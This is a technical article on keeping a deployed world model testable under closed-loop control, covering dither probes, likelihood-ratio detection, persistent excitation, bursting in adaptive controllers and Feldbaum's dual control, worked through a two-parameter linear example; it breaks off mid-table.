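# Deliberate Probing to Keep a Deployed World Model Testable

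## How feedback hides errors in a model

A world model predicts what follows from an action. Examples include an engineer's equation for how a furnace heats up and the neural network a robot uses to compare possible movements before making any of them. People use world models to choose actions and to verify that actions are safe before anyone takes them. The policy, which control engineers call the controller, is the rule that turns observations into actions. A system runs in closed loop when its measured outputs determine its next action.

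In closed-loop operation, the policy determines which actions appear in the data used to judge the model behind it. If the policy always responds to a given situation in the same way, the data show only what follows from that response. The model can therefore be wrong about untried actions for years while all its tested predictions come true. Control engineers met this problem early because they often had to fit models to industrial processes that they could not take off automatic control. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, surveyed a literature that was already growing fast and noted some confusion in it about when such fitting could succeed.

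The usual remedy is to disturb the system on purpose. A probe is any action that a policy or its operator chooses at least partly to test or improve the model. The simplest kind is dither, a small random or periodic signal added to the normal action. Even a system with two unknown numbers can show why probes are useful.

### Two models, one closed loop

Take a system with one measured output y, which the policy should hold near zero, and one input u. At each step

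y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t).

Here a is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next step without any input, b is the effect of one unit of input, and e(t) is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 1. The deployed policy is u(t) = −0.5·y(t). It applies an input half as large as the deviation and in the opposite direction, so its gain is 0.5.

Model A has a = 1 and b = 1. Model B has a = 1.25 and b = 1.5. These are quite different systems. Under A an old deviation simply persists if left alone, while under B it grows by a quarter at every step, though the input is also half again as strong. Now put the policy into each equation:

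Model A: y(t+1) = y(t) − 0.5·y(t) + e(t) = 0.5·y(t) + e(t)

Model B: y(t+1) = 1.25·y(t) − 0.75·y(t) + e(t) = 0.5·y(t) + e(t)

The two closed loops are identical, including their noise. Every possible record of the system has the same probability under A as under B, so neither longer records nor a better estimation method would help distinguish them.

Any a and b with a − 0.5·b = 0.5 give the same loop, so A and B are just two of a whole line of models that fit equally well. Gustavsson and colleagues worked out this first-order case for a general gain and pointed out that knowing the gain does not help to identify the right model, though knowing a in advance would, because the closed loop then fixes b. They also concluded that, under a fixed, noise-free linear policy, the data cannot establish afterwards that a fitted model has the right behaviour outside the loop. Anyone auditing logs has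 to get that assurance from knowledge of the system or of how the experiment was run.

A policy that learns on the job can settle into this position on its own. Suppose the loss at each step is y² + 2u². The gain that minimises the average loss under model A is then exactly 0.5. Consider a learner whose current best estimate is A and which acts as if that estimate were true. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. The learner will apply the gain 0.5, observe a loop with factor 0.5, and keep its estimate. If B is the truth, the best gain is about 0.57, and the learner's average loss will stay about 2% higher than necessary indefinitely, with no sign of the error in the data. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, describe the same problem for linear systems of any size: under a fixed feedback the data depend on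 the model only through the closed loop, so a certainty-equivalent learner may keep collecting data that cannot reveal its error.

### The emergency gain

A 2% loss is nothing much. The trouble starts when somebody uses the model to judge an action that the policy has never taken.

Suppose the operators keep a stronger policy for emergencies, with a gain of 1.6 instead of 0.5. A verifier, meaning a person or program that uses the world model to approve actions in advance, checks this policy with model A. The closed-loop factor is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so deviations change sign at each step and shrink to less than a tenth of their size within five steps. The verifier therefore approves the policy. If model B is correct, however, the factor is 1.25 − 2.4 = −1.15. Deviations still change sign, but they grow by 15% a step and reach ten times their original size in about 17 steps. The policy is unstable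 under every model on the line with b above roughly 1.36.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 and 1 | 1.25 and 1.5 |
| Closed-loop factor at gain 0.5 (deployed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Closed-loop factor at gain 1.6 (emergency) | −0.6, stable | −1.15, unstable |
| Effect on y of a dither of size d | d | 1.5·d |

The error has been in the model from the beginning, but it does almost no harm until the emergency policy takes over. It then becomes decisive, and the first data that could reveal it come from the accident.

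Research on adaptive control has asked when errors hidden by feedback do no damage. Vignola and colleagues call a direction of model error "invisible" if it leaves the data under optimal feedback unchanged, and "harmless" if, to second order, it adds nothing to the cost of the controller designed from the erroneous model. Liu (2026) studies a similar condition in *Controller Identifiability*, requiring that every model change that leaves the loop unchanged under optimal feedback also leave the optimal gain unchanged. Where that condition holds, a designer can control the system well without telling these models apart.

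A verifier needs more than a guarantee that the policy in use is the best one. Suppose the controller minimizes y² alone, with no penalty on the input. The best gain is then a/b, which is 1 both for model A and for a model with a = 2 and b = 2. Under that gain, both models give y(t+1) = e(t), so the data cannot distinguish them, and the difference does not harm control. But at the emergency gain of 1.6, the factor multiplying y(t) is −0.6 for A and −1.2 for the other model. The guarantee therefore does not extend to the actions that the policy leaves out, which are usually the ones people want a verifier for.

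The ambiguity also makes failures hard to diagnose. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, consider an agent that plans with a learned world model and does worse than it could, either because its planning rule is poor or because its model is wrong. They construct a family of two-step worlds in which the total loss is always the same, but the planning rule's share of it ranges from none to all. The deployed agent's episodes have the same distribution in every one of these worlds, so in the worst case no number of episodes makes it possible to choose between "all planner" and "all model" better than chance. The supplied model can be exact on everything the agent does, and the ambiguity can come entirely from actions it never tried. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes the related argument that observing an agent's policy is not enough to identify the true dynamics, because a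 wrong model can rationalise the same policy.

### What a little dither changes

Now let the policy add dither, so that u(t) = −0.5·y(t) + d(t). Each d(t) is an independent random draw with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the log keeps its value. Write r(t) for the part of the next output that the old closed loop does not explain, r(t) = y(t+1) − 0.5·y(t). Then

under model A: r(t) = d(t) + e(t)

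under model B: r(t) = 1.5·d(t) + e(t).

The models' predictions now differ by 0.5·d(t), because the feedback cancels the difference between the models only for inputs proportional to y, and the dither d(t) is not proportional to y.

To weigh the evidence, a monitor computes the likelihood ratio: the probability density of the data under B, divided by their density under A. It starts at 1. Without dither it stays at 1 forever. With dither, its natural logarithm changes at each step by 0.5·d·(r − 1.25·d), and if B is true this equals

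0.125·d² + 0.5·d·e.

The second term averages to zero because the noise is independent of the dither. The average of d² is s², so if B is true, the log of the ratio rises by 0.125·s² per step on average. The same calculation with the roles of A and B swapped shows that it falls at the same average rate if A is true.

This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions, the standard measure of the expected evidence per step against one model when another is true. It is called the information rate here, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For two Gaussians with variance 1, it is half the squared difference of their means, which again gives 0.125·s².

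How much evidence is enough depends on how many false alarms the operators can tolerate, a false alarm being a rejection of model A when A is correct. Say that the monitor rejects A once the data are 1,000 times likelier under B. If A is true, the chance that the ratio ever gets that high is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitor runs. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the monitor needs 6.9 nats, and the average time to collect them is about 6.9 divided by the information rate:

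- at s = 0.1 the rate is 0.00125 nats per step, and rejection takes about 5,500 steps;
- at s = 0.3 the rate is 0.01125 nats per step, and rejection takes about 610 steps.

A better statistical test will not shorten these times much. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that any test that keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α, and is certain to eventually reject the null when the alternative is true, needs on average at least ln(1/α) divided by the KL divergence observations. Their result assumes independent, identically distributed observations. Successive values of y are not independent, but the pairs of d(t) and r(t) are, and they contain all the information relevant to choosing between A and B. The times are averages, though, and single runs vary widely around them, with a standard deviation of about 3,000 steps at s = 0.1.

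The rate grows with the square of the dither, so tripling the dither makes detection nine times as fast. But a larger dither also disturbs the output more. If A is true, the variance of y rises by 1% at s = 0.1 and by 9% at s = 0.3. The best amount of dither depends on how harmful that disturbance is compared with a late discovery. Keeping a record of the dither speeds up detection without disturbing the output further. At s = 0.1, a monitor with the full log needs 5,500 steps, whereas one that has only the outputs would need about 180,000, because it must infer the dither's effect from a slight increase in their variance.

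Simulated systems with more than two unknown numbers behave the same way. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) includes a feedback-controlled system for which it was impossible to reliably identify the correct model without an auxiliary input. With a small auxiliary input under a fixed energy limit, the algorithm found the correct model after 400 steps, and the outputs still roughly followed their reference.

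The same arithmetic applies when the system changes. Suppose it behaves like A today, and wear or a repair turns it into B next month. The detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm. This delay is infinite under the plain policy, but with dither of 0.3 it is on the order of 600 steps for an alarm of similar strictness.

### What "falsifiable" means here

In a deployed system, a model is falsifiable if, were it wrong, the data being collected would reveal this with high probability. A precise definition specifies the alternatives, the policy that generates the data, the tolerable false-alarm probability and a number of steps. Model A is then falsifiable against those alternatives if some test rejects A with at most the tolerable probability when A is true, and with high probability within that number of steps when any of the alternatives is true. Statisticians call the second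 probability the power of the test.

Under the plain policy, A is not falsifiable against B, because the data have the same distribution whichever is true. A test that rejects A one time in a thousand when A is true also rejects it one time in a thousand when B is true, after any number of steps. With dither of 0.1, the likelihood-ratio test above reaches 90% power after roughly 9,400 steps. Whether A is falsifiable in practice then depends on how long 9,400 steps take.

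A wrong model can still forecast accurately. In a world where B is true and the policy is plain, A's one-step forecasts have a mean squared error of 1, which is the variance of the noise, and no model can do better. Forecast errors therefore wouldn't reveal that A is wrong. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much error can stay hidden in models that learn a compact state from images or other complex observations. If the policy's actions vary randomly around their usual value with standard deviation σ, a model can have excess error δ on the policy's own actions and δ/σ² on actions that vary with standard deviation 1. The running example matches this exactly. With dither s, model A's excess error is 0.25·s² on the data and 0.25 on unit-sized variations, so at s = 0.1 it is 100 times larger on the unit-sized variations. The proof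 covers linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and it shows that a model with this much hidden error exists, not that every trained model has it. But in the paper's experiments, with four different nonlinear ways of observing the state, networks trained on data with no such variation also made good predictions for the policy's own actions and bad ones for alternative actions.

Passive monitoring, which means checking forecasts against whatever data the policy happens to produce, can detect some errors. If the true system had a = 1.1 and b = 1, the closed-loop factor would be 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a monitor could reject model A in about 880 steps without dither. Under the same policy, the same monitor can therefore detect one error in A but not another, and closer monitoring does not change this. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*,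 give the example of a brake fault that does not show in ordinary driving but may become obvious when the driver taps the pedal. In their formal example, a fault halves the effect of one of two inputs, and the controller always sets that input to zero. They measure how well a sequence of actions separates the true fault from the wrong hypotheses by the average squared distance between the predicted measurements, relative to their uncertainty. When this measure is zero for some wrong hypothesis, as it is in this example, passive identification cannot work reliably.

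Falsifiability is related to what control theorists call informative data, which are data on which any two different models in the model class make different predictions. The model class is the set of models considered possible before the data arrive. *Identification and the Information Matrix* (Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, 2009) separates informativeness from the question of whether two parameter settings describe the same model, because data can be uninformative even when the model class is sensible. Falsifiability is a weaker requirement in that it concerns only one model and some named rivals, but it also requires a verdict by a stated time, with stated error probabilities.

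The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some conceivable observation would logically contradict it. By that standard, model A is about as falsifiable as a theory with random noise can be, because it makes definite predictions for every input and a single large push would test them severely. The plain policy never makes that push, and the definition used here, unlike Popper's, applies to the theory together with the data actually being collected. Gaussian noise also makes no outcome strictly impossible, so the data can become increasingly improbable under A but never contradict it. Popper needed an additional methodological rule to deal with statements about probability.

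### Variation that nobody planned

Some systems need no deliberate probe because the noise e(t), which already disturbs them at every step, is enough. That would be true here under a slightly more complicated policy. The policy u(t) = −0.4·y(t) − 0.1·y(t−1), for example, applies the same total correction as u(t) = −0.5·y(t) but spreads it over two steps. The next output is then 0.6·y(t) − 0.1·y(t−1) plus noise under model A, and 0.65·y(t) − 0.15·y(t−1) plus noise under model B. A monitor could tell these apart in about 4,200 steps, sooner than with dither of 0.1. *Informative data*, by Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, gives the general rule, which compares the complexity of the controller with that of the model class. The policy with the single gain of 0.5 is one degree too simple to satisfy it. The formal conditions on excitation build on this rule.

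Changing the setpoint can also distinguish the models. If the policy steers towards a target of 1 instead of 0, so that u(t) = −0.5·(y(t) − 1), the output should settle around 1 under model A and around 1.5 under model B. This difference is large enough to establish in about 220 steps, provided the noise has mean zero. If the model class allows an unknown constant external push, model A with such a push explains the higher level equally well, and only changing the target during operation separates the two explanations.

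Policy updates also help distinguish the models. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, proves for this same first-order system that data under two different gains determine both a and b. Each gain fixes one combination of a and b, which gives two equations with one solution. If the operators raised the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 just to improve performance, the factor would become 0.4 under model A and 0.35 under model B. About 4,900 steps at the new gain would then suffice to reject A if B were true.

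This kind of help tends to fade as a system matures, because updates become smaller and rarer once the policy performs well, and good performance narrows the range of situations in the data. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) report a case with a simulated robot arm in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* When the arm wandered evenly in all directions, the data met the conditions under which their learning method recovers the arm's true state up to a linear transformation. When a policy moved the arm towards goals, the data covered only a small region of states and no longer met those conditions.

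## Persistent excitation: what the data must contain

Control engineers have a standard condition for data that vary enough to determine a model's parameters. It applies whether the variation comes from dither, from setpoint changes or from noise. To state it, collect in one vector φ(t) the quantities that the unknown parameters multiply. This vector is the regressor. In the running example a multiplies y(t) and b multiplies u(t), so φ(t) = (y(t), u(t)). The regressor is persistently exciting if there are a window length N and positive numbers α and β such that, for every starting time k,

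αI ≤ φ(k)φ(k)ᵀ + φ(k+1)φ(k+1)ᵀ + … + φ(k+N−1)φ(k+N−1)ᵀ ≤ βI.

Here I is the identity matrix, and ᵀ turns a column vector into a row. In continuous time an integral over the window replaces the sum.

Let v be a direction of length 1 in parameter space, such as the one in which b rises twice as fast as a. Moving the parameters along v changes the model's prediction at time t in proportion to vᵀφ(t). The inequality requires the squares of these changes, summed over any window, to lie between α and β for every v. So α is the least evidence a window can contain about any direction, and β keeps the signals bounded. N is the longest time that can pass before every direction has varied enough to meet the lower bound. It must be at least the number of parameters, because a single step varies only one direction. The value of α depends on the units of the signals, so comparing it between systems with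 different units is meaningless.

### The matrix with and without dither

Under the plain policy u(t) = −0.5·y(t), each product φφᵀ is y² times the matrix with rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.25). The determinant of that matrix is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so it is singular, and the sum of these products is also singular, however many steps are included. The data don't vary in the direction (1, 2), because y + 2u = 0 at every step. Model A, with parameters (1, 1), and model B, with (1.25, 1.5), differ in exactly this direction.

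With dither, y + 2u equals 2·d(t) instead of zero, and the matrix is no longer singular. The table gives the eigenvalues of the average sum over 100 steps when model A is true. The smallest eigenvalue measures the evidence about the direction the data cover least, so it serves as α.

| Standard deviation of dither | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Standard error of b after 10,000 steps |
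|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 167 | no estimate possible |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 167 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 169 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 184 | 0.033 |

These are averages, as they must be for random signals. Gaussian dither will eventually be almost zero throughout some window, so no positive α holds for every window of a fixed length. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, therefore use the term persistent excitation "in expectation". They prove that white-noise dither of any constant nonzero size provides this kind of excitation for a stable linear system.

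The last column comes from the information matrix, which is the per-step average of ψψᵀ divided by the noise variance. Here ψ is the gradient of the model's one-step prediction with respect to its parameters, which in the running example is φ. If the model class contains the true system, the covariance of the estimates is approximately the inverse of the information matrix divided by the number of observations. With dither of 0.1, the standard errors after 10,000 steps are about 0.10 for b and 0.05 for a, but only 0.009 for the closed-loop factor a − 0.5·b. This factor is the combination the policy uses, and the data determine it more than ten times as precisely as b.

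Prediction error is a poor guide to when the dither can stop. Oveissi and Goel point out that in a noise-free linear system, the one-step prediction error of a standard least-squares estimator goes to zero whether or not the regressor is persistently exciting. A rule that reduced the dither as the prediction error shrank could therefore switch the dither off before the parameter estimates were correct.

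### Richness

A single signal is sufficiently rich of order n if the vector of its last n values is persistently exciting. Equivalently, its spectrum is nonzero at at least n frequencies, counting positive and negative frequencies separately. Many authors call the same property "persistently exciting of order n".

A constant has order 1. A sinusoid of frequency ω has order 2 because each value can be computed from the two before it, but not from one alone: u(t) = 2cos(ω)·u(t−1) − u(t−2). Every delayed copy of the sinusoid is a mixture of one sine and one cosine, so the copies span two dimensions. A constant plus a sinusoid therefore has order 3, two sinusoids have order 4, and white noise is rich of every order.

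Oveissi and Goel simulated a noise-free system with six unknown parameters. Its normal input was two sinusoids, which provide only four of the six dimensions needed. The parameter error leveled off well above zero. When they added white noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the input, the error converged to zero.

An input with enough frequencies can still fail to excite the regressor if those frequencies are unlucky. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, in *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification*, give an example with a three-part regressor, which a constant plus one sinusoid would normally excite. One part is the sum of two inputs three steps apart. If the sinusoid has a period of six steps, its contributions to that sum cancel, and the regressor loses a dimension. Such frequencies are rare, so theorems on richness usually hold for "almost all"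 signals of a given order, but an engineer choosing a few test frequencies by hand still has to check for them. For systems with several inputs, Mareels and Gevers (1988), in *Persistency of Excitation Criteria for Linear, Multivariable, Time-Varying Systems*, define richness for vector signals and give conditions under which excitation of one regressor carries over to another.

### Identifiability, informative data and excitation

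*Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, 2009) distinguishes the informativeness of the data, which depends on the experiment, from the identifiability of the parametrisation, which earlier definitions had merged with it. A parametrisation is identifiable if different parameter values always describe different models. If the input effect in the running example were written as a product b₁·b₂, no experiment could separate the two factors, because doubling one and halving the other gives the same model. The original parametrisation by a and b is identifiable, so the problem with the plain policy is only in the experiment.

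Persistent excitation is a property of a signal, so an auditor has to check the right signal. Under the plain policy, the input is −0.5 times a noisy output. It has power at every frequency, so it is rich of every order. An auditor who checked only the input's spectrum would pass this data set, even though it cannot be used to distinguish A from B. A rich input is enough in open loop, where it varies independently of the noise. In closed loop, the auditor must check the regressor, which contains both the input and the output.

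Gustavsson and colleagues' older definition of identifiability depended on the estimation method and the experiment as well as the model. Under the strongest definition of that period, a system with several inputs and a fixed controller was identifiable only if the experimenter excited every reference signal. Bazanella and colleagues note that some engineers took this as a rule for experiments, but show that exciting one reference can be enough and that no external excitation is needed if the controller is sufficiently complex.

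### What the controller contributes

Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a system with one input and one output under a fixed, noise-free linear controller and no external input. How much excitation to add when such conditions fail remained an open question until Gevers and colleagues answered it for the commonly used linear model structures in their 2009 paper.

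Suppose a model predicts the next output from n_a past outputs and n_b past inputs, and the controller uses the current output, n_x earlier outputs and n_y earlier inputs. The noise alone makes the data informative if and only if n_x ≥ n_a or n_y ≥ n_b. Otherwise, the external signal must be rich of order min(n_a − n_x, n_b − n_y).

In the running example, n_a = n_b = 1 and n_x = n_y = 0, so order 1 is enough, and a constant nonzero setpoint provides it. For a model with three past outputs and three past inputs, a purely proportional controller leaves a deficit of 3. A proportional-integral controller, which uses one earlier output and one earlier input, reduces the deficit to 2, which a single sinusoid on the reference can then make up.

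In these results, noise slows down estimation but also provides part of the excitation by varying the outputs. In open loop, a model with three past outputs and three past inputs needs an input of order 3 if noise acts on the system, whereas the noise-free system that Oveissi and Goel simulated needed order 6.

### Switching between two gains

Alternating between gains of 0.5 and 0.6 makes the matrix nonsingular without any dither, because each gain leaves a different direction without variation. If the policy spends half its time at each gain and A is true, the smallest eigenvalue over an average 100 steps is 0.24, about the same as with dither of 0.055. Gains of 0.3 and 0.7 raise it to 4.7, which would otherwise require dither of about 0.24.

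*Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* (Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström, 1974) analysed regulators that alternate between several linear feedback laws. In their later survey, Gustavsson and colleagues state that, without an external input, the number of laws must be at least one plus the ratio of inputs to outputs. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, two laws are enough if the difference between them is invertible.

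They also compared the accuracy of the two methods' estimates for the same disturbance. For a first-order system with a limit on the variance of the output, the best dither and the best switching scheme reached the same optimum, measured by the determinant of the information matrix. Open-loop inputs could not reach it, except in a degenerate case. The running example shows the equality if model A is true and the policy starts from a gain of 1, which minimises the variance of y. Dither of 0.3 then raises that variance by 9% and gives a determinant of 0.098 per step. Alternating between gains of 0.71 and 1.29 gives the same increase in variance and the same determinant.

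The survey therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, first using feedback to make the output as steady as possible, then adding a perturbation or alternating between two gains until the output varies as much as the operators can accept. Its main practical case was a fully loaded supertanker of 255,000 tonnes deadweight in the Indian Ocean. One experiment ran for 78 minutes in open loop, and the other for 59 minutes with a simple autopilot and an added rudder disturbance. The variance of the ship's heading in the second experiment was only about a quarter of that in the first, yet the two fitted models were about equally accurate. This shows that a probe can be informative while the controller keeps the ship close to its course, though a single pair of runs doesn't establish a general rule.

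Switching can make the window long. If operators change the gain once a month, only a window longer than a month is certain to contain both gains, and a change in the system could go undetected for about that long.

### The fundamental lemma

For linear systems without noise, a short record of inputs and outputs can replace the model. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) proved the result behind this, now called the fundamental lemma, in *A note on persistency of excitation*. Suppose a system is linear, time-invariant and controllable, has n internal states, and received an input that is persistently exciting of order L + n. If its recorded trajectory is cut into all its overlapping windows of length L, then every trajectory of length L that the system can produce is a weighted sum of those windows. To predict the outcome of a new input sequence, an engineer finds weights that match the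 new inputs and the starting conditions, then applies the same weights to the recorded outputs.

The order is L + n rather than L because a window's outputs depend on its starting state as well as its inputs, so the record must also cover the possible starting states. Willems and colleagues found this extra depth somewhat surprising. They also give the minimum amount of data, which for the running example without noise is five input-output pairs with suitably chosen inputs. The plain policy would fail however long it ran, because without noise the output and input both halve at each step, so the input has order 1.

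The lemma requires the matrix to have full rank, and even slight noise in the recorded input will usually give it full rank. Real data can therefore pass this test and still give inaccurate predictions. Their accuracy depends on how far the smallest eigenvalue is from zero.

### How long the excitation must last

"Persistent" means that every window must satisfy the bounds. *Robust Hybrid Finite-Time Parameter Estimation Without Persistence of Excitation* (2026) contrasts this with excitation over one finite interval. Persistent excitation is necessary and sufficient for exponential convergence of the classical gradient estimator, which adjusts the parameters a little after each observation and then discards the observation. Estimators that accumulate past data need less excitation. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), the error bound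 can tighten as soon as the data have covered each parameter direction at least once. Gradient-type estimators can also converge under weaker conditions, though more slowly. *On the Fundamental Limit of the Stochastic Gradient Identification Algorithm* (2025) settled nearly all of a 1986 conjecture about how weak the excitation can become before convergence fails.

If the system never changes, the dither can shrink to zero. Oveissi and Goel tie its size to the largest eigenvalue of the estimator's covariance matrix, raised to a power between 0 and 1, so that the dither shrinks more slowly than the remaining uncertainty. They prove that both go to zero while the estimates converge to the true values. Their proof assumes a stable, noise-free linear system with fixed parameters. The covariance in their estimator never increases, so the dither would not return if the system changed after it had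 shrunk. Older schemes keep a small minimum amplitude for this reason, and a deployed model that must remain falsifiable needs something similar.

### Bursting

Adaptive controllers, which keep re-estimating their model and adjusting their gain to match, can fail dramatically when excitation runs out. Many discount old data to follow changes. If the data stop varying in some direction, a discount of 1% per step cuts the stored information about that direction by a factor of about 23,000 in 1,000 steps. A small disturbance can then move the estimate a long way in that direction.

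Suppose model A is true and the loop has been running at a gain of 0.5. A disturbance moves the estimates along the line of equally good models to a = 0.65 and b = 0.3. The one-step predictions are as good as before. The controller then recomputes its gain as a/b, which minimises the variance of y under the estimated model, and gets 2.17. The true closed-loop factor becomes 1 − 2.17 = −1.17, and deviations grow by 17% per step. The large swings provide the missing variation, since the data now come from two different gains. The estimates return to roughly the right values and the loop settles. If nobody adds excitation, the information begins to decay again and the cycle can repeat.

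Control engineers call this bursting. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used estimation algorithms can cause it, and suggested ways to avoid it. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) had found that persistent excitation is also important in a related failure, where disturbances interact with dynamics that the model leaves out. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) connects bursting with the more general point that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so changing the controller based on the model may cause instability.

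### Where the condition falls short

Whether data are persistently exciting depends on the model class. In one simulation, Gevers and colleagues kept the system, controller and reference signal the same but fitted a model with more parameters than necessary. The information matrix, which had been nonsingular for the smaller model, became singular.

This matters most when the true system lies outside the model class. A single sinusoid has order 2, which is enough to excite a two-parameter model in open loop. But any stable linear system responds to a sinusoid with another of the same frequency, described by just its amplitude and phase. A two-parameter model can usually match both exactly, even if the real system is much more complicated. The data then satisfy the excitation condition and the model fits perfectly, but its predictions at other frequencies may be badly wrong. To make the model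 falsifiable, the designer has to choose an input rich enough for a class that includes the suspected alternatives.

Data that excite every direction of the parameters may still not cover every region of states and inputs. With dither of 0.1 under model A, the input has a standard deviation of about 0.59. Suppose the actuator cannot deliver an input larger than 3. The policy would exceed that limit only about once in three million steps, so the linear model would look correct. But the emergency policy, with a gain of 1.6, would command an input of 3.2 at a deviation of 2.

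With neural networks, the two kinds of coverage are linked. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary, so if the data never reach the other side, its outgoing weight has no effect on predictions for those data. Lekang and Lamperski, in *Sufficient Conditions for Persistency of Excitation with Step and ReLU Activation Functions*, give geometric conditions that guarantee excitation for networks with one hidden layer, and show that tracking a reference trajectory can meet them. For larger networks, persistent excitation may be unrealistic. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) notes that when a model has many more parameters than the system has states, a bounded trajectory typically excites only a subspace of the parameters. The paper therefore also bounds the average error of the learned function along the trajectory. This bound doesn't require excitation, but it doesn't apply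 to other trajectories.

Finally, the definition requires only that α be positive. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026), standard assumptions likewise guarantee that an excitation constant exists, but its value still has to be estimated. In the running example, dither of 0.01 and dither of 0.3 both provide persistent excitation in expectation. With dither of 0.01, though, the monitor would need about 550,000 steps on average to reject model A if B were true, which is a little over a year at one step per minute.

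## Dual control: when a probe pays for itself

Persistent excitation is a condition on the data and does not determine how much performance an operator should give up to meet it. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum treated this trade-off as a single optimisation problem, in which the controller chooses each action for both its direct effect and the information it will yield. He called this dual control, which Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* describes as control that is "probing as well as directing". A probe is worthwhile if the better actions it makes possible later improve performance by more than the probe reduces it now.

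### Treating the belief as part of the state

For a known system, an optimal controller chooses the action that minimizes the immediate cost plus the expected later costs, both of which depend on the system's state. If some parameters are unknown, the later costs also depend on how well the controller will know them by then. Feldbaum therefore added the belief to the state. The belief is the probability distribution over the unknown parameters given the data so far. An action changes the physical state, and the measurement that follows updates the belief by Bayes' rule.

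In principle, dynamic programming solves the enlarged problem. It starts at the last stage, where new information has no further use and the best action is simply the one with the lowest expected immediate cost. It then works backwards one stage at a time, using

V(x, p) = min over u of the expected value of [cost now + V(x′, p′)].

Here x is the physical state, p is the belief, and the primes mark their values at the next stage. V is the lowest expected cost from a given stage to the end. The formula has no separate bonus for exploration, so a probe is worthwhile only if it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that machine-learning researchers call the same idea *Bayesian reinforcement learning*, and that engineers now also use "dual control" for methods that only approximate Feldbaum's solution.

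They have had to approximate it because the exact calculation is rarely feasible. Tse (1974) lists the obstacles in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*: the belief may take infinitely many numbers to describe, and V usually has no formula, so it must be stored as a table, along with the best action for every belief at every stage. For a system with three states and six unknown parameters, the means and covariances alone come to 54 numbers, so a table with ten values of each would have 10⁵⁴ entries. Heirung, Ydstie and Foss report in *Dual MPC for FIR Systems* that Åström and Helmersson needed 180 hours of processor time in the 1980s even for a system with one state and one unknown parameter, over a horizon of 30 steps. Computers are much faster now, but the table still grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

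### One unknown gain

Some systems are simple enough to work through by hand. Take

y = b·u + e,

where e is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 1. The controller should bring y to a target of 1, and the loss at each stage is (y − 1)². The gain b is constant but unknown. If the current belief about b is Gaussian with mean m and variance P, the expected loss of an action u is

(m·u − 1)² + P·u² + 1.

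The bracket is the expected miss if the estimate of b is right. P·u² is the extra expected loss because that estimate may be wrong, and it grows with the size of u because u multiplies the error. The final 1 comes from the noise, which no action can reduce.

A certainty-equivalent controller applies u = 1/m. A cautious controller minimises the whole expression and applies u = m/(m² + P), which is always smaller in size. With m = 0.1 and P = 1, the certainty-equivalent controller applies an input of 10, with an expected loss of 101, while the cautious controller applies about 0.1, with an expected loss of 1.99. Unlike a dual controller, neither takes account of what the next measurement will show about b.

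That measurement reduces the variance from P to P/(1 + P·u²), so larger actions give more information and an action of zero gives none. With a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, certainty equivalence gives no action because it would divide by zero. The expected loss is 2 + u², so the cautious action is 0. The output is then pure noise, so the belief doesn't change and the next cautious action is also 0. The controller therefore chooses 0 forever, with an expected loss of 2 per stage, although the loss would be only 1 if b were known.

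Control engineers call this turn-off, and it can happen even when the mean isn't exactly zero. At m = 0.1, the cautious action is so small that the variance would take about 50 steps to halve if the mean stayed there. If the parameters can also drift, the problem gets worse by itself. Large uncertainty makes the inputs small, small inputs yield little information, and the uncertainty grows further, as Heirung and Mesbah explain in *Perspectives on Stochastic Predictive Control with Autonomous Model Adaptation*.

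### How the horizon decides

Suppose the controller leaves turn-off with a first action of 1. This raises the expected loss of the first stage from 2 to 3. If the measured output is 1.4, the belief moves to a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.5. The cautious action is now about 0.71, and its expected loss is about 1.5 instead of 2. Other outputs would reduce the loss by different amounts. The whole reduction comes from moving the mean away from zero, so an output of exactly 0 would give no reduction. The variance would still halve, but the mean and the cautious action would both stay at 0.

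Averaged over all outputs, the saving at each later stage is the mean of

u²w²/(1 + u²w²),

where w is a standard normal variable. For a first action of 0.5 this is about 0.16, and for a first action of 1 it is about 0.34. The costs are u², which gives 0.25 and 1. The table shows the net gain over staying at zero for different numbers of later stages.

| Later stages | Net gain, first action 0.5 | Net gain, first action 1 | Best first action |
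|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.66 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.31 | 0.4 |
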